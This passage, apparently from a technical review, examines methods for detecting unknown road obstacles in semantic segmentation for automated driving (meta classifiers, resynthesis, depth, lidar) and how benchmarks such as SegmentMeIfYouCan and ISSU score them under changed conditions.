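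The classifier may transfer to some extent. Its features do not describe an object's colour or texture, and a false alarm along a kerb may have a similar shape and entropy in any city. A logistic regression with about 80 weights also cannot memorise many individual proposals. But the features include a proposal's position and the classes around it, so the classifier could learn where the LostAndFound obstacles usually stand, which would not help with a branch at the roadside.

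*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, a later overview by Chan and colleagues, does not settle the question. It reprints the same LostAndFound counts, and it tests entropy maximization on RoadObstacle21 only with pixel scores, without the classifier.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The A2D2 experiment by Oberdiek and colleagues is a real transfer test because their second model was trained only on familiar data. But the model evaluated large segments of the label map rather than OoD proposals, so the experiment provides little evidence about small obstacles or about how well a classifier can clean up an entropy map.

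Maag and colleagues ran the missing test for proposals. They used the same approach as on LostAndFound, entropy maximization followed by logistic regression. They trained one version of the classifier on the dataset being tested, leaving out one whole video at a time, and another version on the other dataset. They averaged F1 over several minimum overlaps, so overlapping an object by a single pixel is not enough to score well.

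| Test dataset | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SOS (real) | 50.3 | 35.8 |
| CWL (simulated) | 47.6 | 45.5 |

The classifier trained on real videos worked almost as well on simulated videos as one trained on simulated videos. When the classifier was trained on simulated videos and tested on real ones, the score fell by 14 points. This is the more worrying direction because a developer would most like to train on simulated objects, which are cheap to label, and use the classifier on real roads.

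Both same-dataset scores are probably somewhat inflated because some objects appear in more than one video, so leaving out a video does not always remove its objects from the training data. Maag and colleagues argue that the uncertainty features still differ between the videos. They also tuned the entropy threshold separately for each test dataset, to 0.72 for SOS and 0.81 for CWL, so even the transfer scores depend on some information about the test data. Both thresholds are much higher than the 0.3 chosen for LostAndFound, so one value probably won't work for every dataset.

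On SOS, the loss came almost entirely from the nearest objects. Within 4 metres, the score fell from 49.2 with the same-dataset classifier to 23.6 with the one trained on simulated videos. Beyond 4 metres, the two classifiers scored within about two points of each other, and the one trained on simulated videos was slightly better beyond 12 metres.

The tracking results suggest that the classifier trained on simulated videos was too lenient on real ones. It left many false alarms, but the system lost track of only 3 of the 26 objects for most of their time in view, the same number as with the other classifier. The classifier trained on SOS seems to have been too strict on the simulated videos. With it, the system tracked 16 of the 18 object types for a smaller share of their frames, though false alarms fell for several object types that had many.

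If this reading is right, much of the loss comes from a badly placed cut-off, and the classifier may still rank proposals fairly well on new data. A modest number of labelled proposals from the new roads might then be enough to correct the cut-off. Maag and colleagues do not report the transferred classifiers' AUROC, which would test the ranking directly.

They also do not report scores without a classifier. Shoeb and colleagues report such scores for proposals from the RbA score on the same three datasets. Their system looks for proposals only in the road area the network predicts. The table gives the averaged F1, including for a version that uses the true road area.

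| Dataset | Without classifier | With classifier | With classifier and true road area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 19.7 | 53.6 | 68.9 |
| WOS | 28.3 | 48.5 | 73.9 |
| CWL | 23.0 | 60.2 | 63.9 |

The classifier improves the score by 20 to 37 points, so it helps with a newer mask-based network as well as with softmax entropy. But Shoeb and colleagues do not say which data they trained it on. Their results for the older entropy method, 50.4 on SOS and 47.6 on CWL, almost exactly match those of the same-dataset classifiers in the earlier study. They probably trained on the test datasets too, in which case these gains do not show that the classifier transfers to new datasets.

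Using the true road area instead of the predicted one adds as much as 25 points, because many of the remaining false alarms are on pavements, which the predicted area sometimes includes. A developer could improve the road outline using ordinary street images, without labelling any unknown objects. If the outline could be made nearly perfect, this would help more on WOS than the classifier does.

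## Finding the objects that raise no alarm

A meta classifier can only classify the segments it receives. If a segmentation network confidently labels a crate as road, the label map contains no crate segment and the crate's pixels stay below the entropy threshold, so the classifier never receives the crate. On LostAndFound, 191 of about 1,660 objects had no proposal at an entropy threshold of 0.3, even after retraining.

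Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, distinguish three outcomes for an unknown object. The network may give the whole object one wrong class, such as "person" for a bird. It may split the object into several classes, such as person, vegetation and terrain for a dog. Or it may blend the object into its surroundings, as when it labels boxes as street. A classifier can examine the size and shape of the segments that the bird and the dog produce, but the boxes produce no segments of their own.

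### Changing the decision rule

The cheapest remedy leaves the network alone and changes how its probabilities become labels. The standard rule picks the class $y$ with the highest probability $p(y \mid x)$. These probabilities partly reflect how common each class was in the training images. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}$$

and $p(x)$ is the same for every class. The maximum likelihood rule therefore picks the class with the highest $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the share of training images that show class $y$ at that pixel position. The following pixel has invented numbers.

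| Category | Probability | Share in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Vehicle | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Human | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.0 |

The standard rule labels the pixel as flat ground, and the maximum likelihood rule labels it as human. Flat ground is 25 times as common as humans here, which is roughly the ratio of road to person pixels in Cityscapes.

Rottmann and colleagues treat both rules as special cases of minimising an expected loss. If overlooking class $y$ incurs a loss of $\psi(y)$, the best choice is the class with the highest $\psi(y)\,p(y \mid x)$. The maximum likelihood rule sets $\psi(y) = 1/p(y)$, so it treats rarer classes as more important. This can misplace priorities, because walls, fences and poles fill about as few Cityscapes pixels as pedestrians and so get similar weights.

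Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *MetaFusion*, avoided that problem by merging the classes into eight categories, of which "human" is by far the rarest. They looked for human segments that appear under the maximum likelihood rule but touch no human segment in the standard label map. A gradient boosting model filters these extra segments, and those it rejects get their standard labels back. The table shows the results for human segments in the 500 Cityscapes validation images.

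| Network and rule | False | Missed | Extra false segments per recovered human | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobilenetV2, standard | 865 | 839 | – | 68.4% |
| MobilenetV2, maximum likelihood | 4,885 | 476 | 11.1 | 60.0% |
| MobilenetV2, MetaFusion | 1,606 | 553 | 2.6 | 68.0% |
| Xception65, standard | 774 | 679 | – | 75.3% |
| Xception65, maximum likelihood | 3,003 | 421 | 8.6 | 70.5% |
| Xception65, MetaFusion | 1,272 | 508 | 2.9 | 75.0% |

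With MobilenetV2, MetaFusion keeps 79% of the humans that the new rule recovers and removes most of the extra false segments. A slightly weaker correction, which divides by $0.01 + 0.99\,p(y)$ instead of $p(y)$, gives a better trade-off. It leaves 1,247 false and 611 missed segments, or 1.7 extra false segments per recovered human.

The new errors are predictions of people where there are none, many of them near the image borders, where the position-specific shares distort the result. The classifier relies most on whether the network predicts a bicycle next to the segment, which is a sensible cue for cyclists but helps little with a pedestrian standing alone.

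The method also needs some trace of the object in the probabilities. If the pixel above had a human probability of 0.0001, the ratio would be only 0.005, and the label would stay the same. Chan and colleagues saw a milder form of this with Xception65, whose more confident output produced fewer extra segments to judge. They tested the method only on humans, a known class. A crate might appear as a segment of some rare class, so such segments could serve as OoD proposals. This is only a suggestion, but it would be easy to test.

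### Adding a depth estimate

A crate can be the same colour as the road but still stand above it. *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (Maag and Rottmann, 2022) uses this difference in height by adding two networks. The first estimates the distance at every pixel from the same single photograph. The second receives only this depth map and separates the foreground, meaning road users, from the background.

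A pixel counts as foreground if either the segmentation network or the depth branch labels it as such. Pixels that only the depth branch labels as foreground get the foreground class with the highest softmax probability. A crate may therefore be mislabeled as "car", but it still becomes a segment. A meta classifier then removes the segments it classifies as false.

Maag and Rottmann trained everything except the depth estimators on Cityscapes and tested on three other datasets. India Driving contains Indian streets with animals and auto rickshaws. The table gives the AUPRC for whole foreground segments as a percentage, and all results use a meta classifier. BTS and Monodepth2 are depth estimators.

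| Test images | Segmentation only | With BTS | With Monodepth2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepLabv3+* | | | |
| A2D2 | 68.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| LostAndFound | 40.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| India Driving | 84.1 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| *DualGCN* | | | |
| A2D2 | 48.6 | 42.2 | 49.0 |
| LostAndFound | 36.8 | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| India Driving | 84.6 | 92.2 | 92.4 |

At equal precision, adding estimated depth raised recall by up to 13.2 percentage points on the new datasets. The gain was smaller on LostAndFound, the dataset that matters most for unknown objects. With DeepLabv3+ at 80% precision, recall there rose from 39% to at most 48%, so the system still missed more than half of the obstacles. The depth estimator uses the same photograph as the segmentation network, so it can probably also mistake a small object for flat road.

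The failure with DualGCN on A2D2 came mainly from the meta classifier. At 80% precision, recall fell from 59% to 27% with BTS. After Maag and Rottmann retrained only the classifier, on about 100 labelled A2D2 images, recall rose to 81%. A classifier trained on Cityscapes evidently cannot always handle extra segments from a new setting.

Inaccurate depth maps also make segment boundaries inaccurate. On Cityscapes, mIoU fell by 4 to 6 points. A system could keep the original label map for steering and use the merged one only for warnings. The two extra networks run in parallel with the segmentation network, but the second can start only after the first finishes, so the warning may arrive later than the labels.

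### Using earlier video frames

A real obstacle usually stays in view for many frames, while a false segment may appear and disappear between frames. Maag and colleagues use this difference in the video version of MetaSeg described earlier, where the classifier also receives each segment's history.

The tracking algorithm follows segments between frames without an additional neural network. It shifts each segment by the distance it moved between the previous two frames, then looks for a segment of the same class in the new frame. The two match if the shifted segment covers at least 35% of the new one. If a segment disappears for a few frames, the algorithm fits a straight line to its earlier positions to predict where it should reappear.

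Earlier frames help some classifiers more than others. On KITTI with human labels, logistic regression had its highest AUROC with a single frame, gradient boosting with six frames and a neural network with ten. Maag and colleagues report a gain of 5 points in AUROC over the original MetaSeg, but they compare a flexible model that uses several frames with a linear model that uses one, so the video alone contributes less than 5 points.

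*Improving Video Instance Segmentation by Light-weight Temporal Uncertainty Estimates* (2020) gives a more practical measure for networks that outline individual objects. A classifier with tracked features reduced false positives by up to 44% compared with a plain score threshold, without missing more objects.

None of this creates a segment for an object the network misses in every frame. Video helps indirectly by improving the filter, which lets a developer lower the proposal threshold and accept more candidates. The tracker could also keep a warning active at the predicted position when a suspicious segment disappears. Neither study tests this on unknown objects, and some warnings would persist after the object has gone. At ten frames per second, a warning held for ten frames lasts one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

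### Rebuilding the image from its labels

All the methods so far use segments or probabilities that the network produces. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) instead compare the photograph with a street scene that an image generator draws from the labels alone. If the network labelled a crate as road, the generator draws plain road there, and the crate shows up as a difference between the two images. The method can therefore detect objects that the network confidently mislabels.

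A discrepancy network learns which differences between the two images matter. Subtracting one image from the other would not be enough, because the label map does not record details such as the colour of a car or the pattern of a façade. To train the network, Lis and colleagues gave random objects in correct label maps a wrong class and generated images from the altered maps. The network had to find the altered objects, so training required no examples of unknown ones.

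The method outperformed dropout and ensemble uncertainty on LostAndFound and the RoadAnomaly images, though it still raised false alarms. Some of these were real objects that the annotators had not marked, such as a rubbish bin.

Image resynthesis works poorly when the network splits an object into many small patches of different classes, because the generator cannot draw a sensible image from such a map and the comparison becomes unreliable. But entropy is usually high in these patches, so the two signals complement each other. Di Biase and colleagues combine them in SynBoost, which gives the discrepancy network the softmax entropy, the probability margin and a measure of how much the two images differ in their features. They also train the discrepancy network on void objects from Cityscapes. The table shows how removing parts of the method changed the results on the public Fishyscapes LostAndFound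 images, averaged over five training runs.

| Version | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain resynthesis | 6% | 48% |
| SynBoost without void objects or uncertainty maps | 15% | 63% |
| SynBoost without uncertainty maps | 39% | 64% |
| SynBoost without final averaging | 58% | 66% |
| Full SynBoost | 55% | 40% |

The void objects and the uncertainty maps each add about 20 points of AUPRC. The last step averages the discrepancy network's output with the uncertainty maps, which mainly lowers FPR95. Void objects help here even though they made entropy maximization worse on LostAndFound. One likely reason is that SynBoost leaves the segmentation network unchanged, so poor training outliers cannot raise the entropy of ordinary pixels.

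SynBoost keeps the network's label accuracy, but it runs a generator and a comparison network after the segmentation. Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that this takes longer than a single network that produces both outputs. The comparison runs at a quarter of the original resolution to save memory and time, so a distant box of 12 by 12 pixels shrinks to 3 by 3. A version with faster networks reached an AUPRC of 36%.

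### Erasing obstacles from the road

A generator trained on German streets reproduces German asphalt, which can make an unfamiliar road surface look like an anomaly. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by erasing a square of 200 by 200 pixels from the road and filling it with an inpainting network that uses a surrounding area of 400 by 400 pixels. Successive squares overlap by 70%, so at least one is likely to cover a whole obstacle. A discrepancy network then compares the filled image with the original.

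Its training images are Cityscapes scenes with people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs pasted onto the road. The table compares versions on the paper's own Road Obstacles images, taken in daylight, and on the hidden Fishyscapes LostAndFound images. Each entry gives AUPRC followed by FPR95, both in per cent and calculated only over the road.

| Version | Road Obstacles | Fishyscapes LostAndFound |
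|---|---|---|
| Full method, true road area | 85.4 / 1.8 | 91.3 / 1.0 |
| Full method, predicted road area | 84.7 / 2.3 | 84.8 / 99.1 |
| Without erasing | 81.9 / 2.8 | 82.6 / 97.5 |
| Generator instead of erasing | 69.9 / 8.4 | 68.2 / 99.9 |
| Direct colour difference | 15.3 / 40.2 | 23.1 / 84.8 |
| Gaps in the predicted road only | 13.4 / 85.1 | 42.6 / 91.2 |

Erasing contributes surprisingly little. Without it, the comparison network received two copies of the original photograph and lost only two or three points of AUPRC. Most of the performance must come from training on pasted obstacles, so a developer who lacks the resources for inpainting could try a plain obstacle network first.

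The direct colour difference performs badly because inpainting never reproduces road markings and surface texture exactly. The discrepancy network learns to ignore most of these differences, but it doesn't ignore every new one. In snowfall, flakes can trigger false alarms, and AUPRC falls from 84.7% to 55.3% with the predicted road area.

The FPR95 of 99.1% has a different cause. The method searches only the road area predicted by the segmentation network, which in one example excluded an obstacle beside a vehicle's shadow. Lis and colleagues argue that this is safe because a car will not drive where it detects no road. The argument holds only if the planner treats every excluded region as blocked, including small patches in the car's own lane. Chan and colleagues also note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the method assumes a known road area.

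### Gaps in the road and a language check

The last row of that table gives results for a simple method that flags any hole in the predicted road. It fails with the older segmentation network that Lis and colleagues used. Yan and Elger revive it with Mask2Former and use the image-text model CLIP to discard holes that match a known class.

Their method raised the AUPRC on the public Fishyscapes LostAndFound images from 17.2% for the original Maskomaly to 67.4%, and to 75.0% when the general phrases for unexpected objects were added. FPR95 fell from 35.7% to 11.2% with or without those phrases. On the validation images of RoadObstacle21, AUPRC rose from 88.5% to 93.2%, while on RoadAnomaly21 it fell from 94.1% to 92.8%. RoadAnomaly21 has only ten validation images, so the drop means little.

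Despite these gains, the method still misses the crate if the network confidently labels it as road. The road mask then covers the crate without leaving a hole, so CLIP never receives an image of it. A stain, a reflection or a bright road marking could create a hole where there is no obstacle. CLIP can also dismiss a real obstacle, such as a large toy car, because it resembles a known class.

LARAD, the layout-based method described earlier, is similarly restricted because its added branch attends only to patches with an anomaly score above 0.1. Mu and colleagues also tried giving every patch the same score, so that the branch could attend to the whole image. On RoadAnomaly, AUPRC fell only from 94.1% to 93.3%, and FPR95 rose from 4.0% to 5.6%. That loss might be acceptable in a system built to catch confidently mislabelled objects, although the experiment does not measure how many such objects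 the wider search finds.

LARAD processes 13.8 images per second on a desktop graphics card. Its new errors come from unfamiliar layouts as well as unfamiliar textures. Mu and colleagues give examples of false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains.

### Measuring the obstacle with lidar

Lidar measures distances directly, which gives it evidence that photographs lack. A model must still decide which points are unusual, and small objects return few points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) starts from LIDO, a network that gives every lidar point an anomaly score by comparing its features with those of known classes. It then refines these features with images from eight cameras.

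ReinSeg divides the ground into cells of 25 by 25 cm. For each cell that contains lidar points, it retrieves relevant features from all eight images, without using the cameras' calibration. The retrieved features may change a point's lidar features by at most 10% of their length, so that LIDO's scoring still applies. Training uses only labels for known classes.

The test set, from the Spotting the Unexpected benchmark, has 1,960 scans with about 194 million points, 87,499 of which belong to unknown objects.

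| Version | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to the benchmark's training scans | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Adapted, with an added module but no images | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| ReinSeg without the 10% limit | 18.4% | 77.8% |

Most of the drop in FPR95 comes from adapting the lidar network to the benchmark. Part of that training used camera images, but the adapted network scores lidar points without them. Using the images raises AUPRC by 2.7 points over the same kind of module without them. Replacing them with images from a different place on the same drive reduced AUPRC only to 35.0%, so the model depends less on the exact scene than its design suggests. This helps when cameras fail. Even with all eight images black, ReinSeg stayed at least 6 points above the original LIDO.

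An FPR95 of 10.6% is still far too high for an alarm. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, ReinSeg also flags 20.6 million normal ones, nearly all of them on the road surface. That is about 10,500 wrongly flagged points per scan, while a scan has an average of 45 points on unknown objects. ReinSeg takes 46 milliseconds per scan on a desktop graphics card, compared with 31 for LIDO.

### Combining the new signals with the segment classifier

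The decision rule and the depth branch need the meta classifier and its hand-made features to remove false segments. The video method extends those features over time, while the discrepancy networks replace them with features learned from pairs of images. CLIP also replaces them by evaluating each hole by its appearance. ReinSeg scores single points and has no segment classifier. Colling and colleagues' lidar version of MetaSeg could perhaps be combined with ReinSeg to evaluate groups of flagged points, but this is only a proposal.

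Most of these outputs could also become extra inputs to a logistic regression. For each OoD proposal, the inputs could include the mean discrepancy score, the best CLIP match to a known class, the difference in depth from the surrounding road and the height of any lidar points. SynBoost offers some support for this, because adding uncertainty maps to its image comparison clearly improved pixel-level results. The full set of features has not been tested on whole proposals.

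Extra features would not help with the 191 LostAndFound objects that have no proposal. The new signals must also create proposals, for example wherever either the entropy or the discrepancy score is high. Entropy alone misses 11.5% of the objects. If a second detector independently missed 20%, the two combined would miss only 2.3%, or about 38 objects. The real number would probably be higher, because small, distant and low-contrast objects are hard for every camera-based method. This makes lidar the most valuable second source in principle, despite its current false alarm rate.

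The classifier would then need retraining on proposals from all sources, because a false alarm on a road marking can have low entropy and a regular shape, unlike the uncertain edges that the original classifier learned to reject. The A2D2 results suggest that about 100 labelled images from the new setting could be enough, but the A2D2 images contained mostly known road users. A classifier for unknown objects would need examples that the segmentation network missed with high confidence, which a developer cannot find by searching for high uncertainty.

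## Testing the warnings under changed conditions

A developer who has combined several signals still needs to know whether the warnings work on roads, in weather and with cameras that the training images did not cover. Most results so far come from tests that change few of these conditions, and many are based on pixel counts, which reveal little about how many objects a system finds.

### Two tracks with hidden labels

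Chan and colleagues split the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark into two tracks because detecting unknown objects and detecting things a car must not hit are different tasks. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images of different scenes, which together contain 262 labelled anomalies of 26 types. An anomaly is anything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and it can appear anywhere in the image.

RoadObstacle21 has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 labelled obstacles of 31 types, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Anything surrounded by road counts as an obstacle, whatever its class, so the labels don't depend on whether a rickshaw is classed as a car. The scoring ignores everything outside the road, including false alarms on the pavement. This makes the task easier than real driving, where a car has to find the road itself.

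The test images are public but their labels are not, so developers submit predictions to a server and cannot tune a method directly on the correct answers. They can still learn from repeated submissions, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the field may overfit to the benchmark. Their experiments exclude 85 images with night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, because the change in appearance was so large. The main results therefore include only milder bad weather.

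### Counting objects instead of pixels

The object scores start from connected groups of pixels. For a labelled object $k$, let $\hat{K}(k)$ be all the OoD proposals that overlap it, taken together, and let $A(k)$ be the pixels of all other labelled objects. The segment-wise IoU is

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

This is the adjusted IoU from MetaSeg, except that it starts from a true object instead of a predicted segment. Removing $A(k)$ avoids penalising a proposal for merging two neighbouring objects. An object counts as found if its sIoU is above a threshold $\tau$, and as missed otherwise.

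False alarms need a different measure, because a false proposal may overlap no object. The positive predictive value (PPV) of a proposal is the share of its pixels that lie on labelled objects. If the PPV is $\tau$ or lower, the proposal is a false alarm. The final score is F1, calculated from the numbers of found objects, missed objects and false alarms instead of from pixels. The benchmark averages it over 11 values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

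Suppose an image shows a box of 100 pixels next to a tyre of 300. A single proposal of 450 pixels covers 80 pixels of the box, 290 of the tyre and 80 of road. For the box, the union is 100 + 450 − 80 = 470 pixels, and removing the 290 tyre pixels leaves 180, so the sIoU is 80/180 = 0.44. The ordinary IoU would be 80/470 = 0.17. For the tyre, the sIoU is 290/380 = 0.76. The proposal's PPV is 370/450 = 0.82, so it never counts as a false alarm.

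At $\tau = 0.25$ both objects count as found and F1 is 1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the box counts as missed and F1 falls to 2/3. The average F1 over all 11 thresholds is 0.79. The LostAndFound counts required only one shared pixel, and under that rule F1 would have been 1.

The benchmark turns pixel scores into proposals by applying a threshold, by default the one that gives the best pixel F1 on the test data. It then discards proposals smaller than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21. A car's threshold would have to be chosen without the test data, so the published object scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

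### A high pixel score with poor object scores

Entropy maximization has an AUPRC of 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21 but an averaged F1 of only 34.5%. The counts show where the difference comes from.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 177 | 85 | 413 | 41.5% |
| 0.50 | 147 | 115 | 421 | 35.4% |
| 0.75 | 99 | 163 | 439 | 24.8% |

At $\tau = 0.5$ the method misses 44% of the objects and raises about four false alarms per image, even after the benchmark discards the small proposals. The number of false alarms hardly depends on $\tau$, so most of them are in the wrong place rather than just badly outlined. The number of objects found depends strongly on $\tau$, so many proposals cover only part of an object or extend far beyond it.

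Large objects dominate AUPRC, so it hides poor detection of small ones. In RoadAnomaly21, anomalies fill up to 40% of a single image. A lead in AUPRC can also disappear when methods are scored by object. On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost has an AUPRC of 70.3% and the method that erases parts of the road has 52.6%, but their averaged F1 scores are 40.4% and 40.2%.

Part of the problem is how pixel scores are converted into object proposals. *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) notes that a suitable threshold is hard to choose and that the resulting masks are often fragmented. Its method, S2M, uses the anomaly scores to prompt a segmentation model that outlines the whole object. Averaged over several benchmarks, S2M improved IoU by about 20% and mean F1 by about 40%. A developer with good pixel-level results but bad object counts could therefore try improving the outlines before replacing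 the anomaly score.

### Changing the country, the camera and the light

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* mixes many conditions, so you cannot tell which one caused a bad result. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a dataset built to separate them. Its images show Indian roads, which are crowded and often have no clear edge. The annotated test images are labelled for the 19 Cityscapes classes and for anomalies on the road or within two metres of it, such as tyres, animals, barricades, heaps of sand and deep potholes.

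The training part has 3,436 images without anomalies. The static test part has 980 images collected in the same way as the training images. The temporal part has 21,118 frames from 103 dashcam videos, and 1,140 of these frames have labels. Training on ISSU or Cityscapes and testing on the static or temporal part gives four combinations. The table shows AUPRC followed by FPR95 over the whole image, in per cent.

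| Method | ISSU to static | Cityscapes to static | ISSU to dashcam | Cityscapes to dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, with outlier images | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 37.7 / 29.4 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
| UNO, with outlier images | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 92.9 | 30.4 / 89.7 | 37.2 / 92.4 |
| PixOOD, without | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 6.2 / 56.5 | 4.8 / 80.7 |

(UNO adds an outlier class to a mask-based network and combines it with the network's uncertainty.)

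With matching training data, RbA flags 4% of the ordinary pixels in order to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. With Cityscapes training it flags 81%, which is too many for the warning to be useful at that setting. At a fixed false positive rate of 5%, however, RbA and UNO still catch 79% of the anomalous pixels. Most anomalous pixels therefore still stand out after the change of country, but some of the rest score lower than most ordinary pixels. Laskar and colleagues examined these cases and found objects that the methods had missed partly or completely, silent failures that no uncertainty threshold can fix.

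Detection also gets much worse on the dashcam videos, even when the training images come from India. Some of the drop in AUPRC occurs because anomalies are rarer, making up 1.2% of the dashcam pixels and 2.2% of the static ones. FPR95 does not depend on that share, and for UNO it rises from 3% to 90%. The videos differ in scenes as well as camera, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of image quality.

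Restricting the test to the road changes the ranking. When the training and test data match, RbA has an AUPRC of 95.8% and PixOOD 93.1%. When both are trained on Cityscapes and tested on dashcam images, RbA falls to 37.9%, while PixOOD falls only to 84.3%, with an FPR95 of 10.8%. Roads look similar in most countries, but their surroundings differ. A developer who compared the two methods only on matching data would have chosen RbA, which fails after the change.

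PixOOD's object scores are much worse than its pixel scores, though. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* reports an averaged F1 of 27.9% for PixOOD on the road with matching data, where its AUPRC is 93.1%. UNO has almost the same AUPRC, 94.0%, but an F1 of 41.5%. PixOOD covers the true obstacles slightly better than UNO (mean sIoU 64.6% against 62.1%), but its mean PPV is only 22.9%, so it must produce many false proposals.

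Across all the methods, AUPRC and F1 agree fairly well on ISSU, perhaps because the anomalies vary so much in size. A straight line through the results explains 84% of the variation on one test part and 86% on the other. AUPRC is thus a reasonable way to discard weak methods early, but it is less useful for choosing between strong ones. Laskar and colleagues list a best AUPRC of about 95% for both RoadObstacle21 and the static ISSU roads, but a best F1 of 75.0% for RoadObstacle21 and 41.5% for the static ISSU roads.

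Darkness, rain and fog have a similar effect to the change of country. On the static images, RbA's AUPRC falls only from 79.6% in daylight to 75.4% in poor light, but its FPR95 rises from 3.4% to 74.4%. Only 132 static images have poor light, so a handful of missed objects could account for the rise in FPR95. UNO's results on these images match another method's to every digit, which looks like a copying error.

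Performance also depends on the size of the anomaly. On the static images, PixOOD has an F1 of 44% for small anomalies and 20% for very large ones, while RbA has 33% and 70%. An average over all sizes would hide that PixOOD does worse on very large anomalies and RbA does worse on small ones.

A flagged pixel loses its class label, so an oversensitive detector degrades the segmentation map that the car steers by. Because the test images have class labels, Laskar and colleagues can measure this effect with open IoU, which counts false alarms and missed anomalies as labelling errors. With the threshold at 95% recall, RbA lowers the mIoU on static images from 72.9% to 67.8% with matching training data, and from 57.5% to 11.9% with Cityscapes training.

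### A segment classifier in fog, rain, snow and darkness

ISSU tests methods that score pixels or masks. The best evidence on whether a segment classifier still works when conditions change comes from Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*. Using three already trained segmentation networks, they fitted a version of MetaSeg on the segments of 300 Cityscapes images, then applied it unchanged to 200 other Cityscapes images and to two sets of ACDC images, which show fog, night, rain and snow.

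As in the original MetaSeg, a segment counts as false only if it overlaps no true region of its class. In each image, Kang and colleagues removed the 10% of segments that a score ranked as most suspect and measured how many of the rest were false. They compared MetaSeg with two rankings from a separate logistic regression that gives each segment a probability of being false. One ranks segments by this probability and the other by its entropy. The table covers the 200 Cityscapes images and the first ACDC set of 406 images.

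| Network and images | AUROC, MetaSeg | AUROC, failure probability | Still false, MetaSeg | Still false, failure probability | Still false, forecast entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab, Cityscapes | 0.842 | 0.838 | 24.7% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepLab, ACDC | 0.707 | 0.747 | 57.6% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 0.736 | 0.812 | 37.1% | 36.0% | 38.9% |
| SegFormer, ACDC | 0.709 | 0.756 | 53.9% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
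| OCRNet, Cityscapes | 0.838 | 0.839 | 27.2% | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| OCRNet, ACDC | 0.756 | 0.791 | 49.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% |

The second ACDC set, with 400 images, gave nearly the same results. For DeepLab, MetaSeg's AUROC was again 0.707, and 57.2% of the remaining segments were false.

An AUROC of 0.707 is still well above chance, so the classifier keeps some of its ability to rank segments, but its probabilities degrade more. For DeepLab, log loss, which penalizes confident wrong forecasts, rises from 0.455 to 0.641, close to the 0.693 that results from giving every segment a 50% chance of being false. A developer who derives an alarm threshold from these probabilities and the harm each type of error causes would therefore get a poorly placed threshold in bad weather.

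Most of the increase from 24.7% to 57.6% comes from the segmentation network rather than the classifier. If 57.6% of the retained segments are false, then at least 0.9 × 57.6% = 52% of all segments were false before the removal. For Cityscapes, this share is at most 0.9 × 24.7% + 10% = 32%. The network also splits ACDC images into more segments, with an average of 139 scored segments per image compared with 93 for Cityscapes.

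If 52% of the segments are false and the system may remove only 10% of all segments, even a perfect ranking would leave more than 46% of the remaining segments false. The false share among the retained segments therefore reflects the budget as much as the classifier, and a fixed 10% is far too small for a network that performs this badly.

### Why MetaSeg beats one ranking and not the other

The three networks and four image sets give twelve comparisons. One of the sets is the 300 fitting images, which Kang and colleagues scored with held-out folds. MetaSeg left fewer false segments than forecast entropy in all twelve comparisons. It was worse than the plain failure probability in ten, and in the other two the confidence interval included zero.

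"Entropy" here means the logistic regression's uncertainty about a whole segment, not the softmax entropy at a pixel. Three hypothetical segments illustrate the consequence.

| Failure probability | Forecast entropy | Removed by failure probability | Removed by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | First | Last |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | Second | First |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | Last | Second |

Ranking by forecast entropy keeps the segment that is almost certainly false, because a near-certain forecast has low entropy. MetaSeg and the failure probability both remove that segment first. Beating forecast entropy at this task is therefore easy and is little evidence of MetaSeg's quality.

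Forecast entropy is meant to retain the segments whose forecasts are most reliable. It did better than MetaSeg at this in all twelve comparisons, as measured by the log loss of the retained forecasts. A developer who wants fewer false segments should ignore it, and a paper that uses it as the only baseline for reducing false segments makes its own method look better than it is.

The "plain" failure probability is closely related to MetaSeg because it comes from a logistic regression on 18 measures of size, shape and uncertainty plus the predicted class. The result therefore does not show that a trivial method beats segment classifiers. Kang and colleagues do not compare either model with a ranking by segment size or mean probability margin, which would be more revealing.

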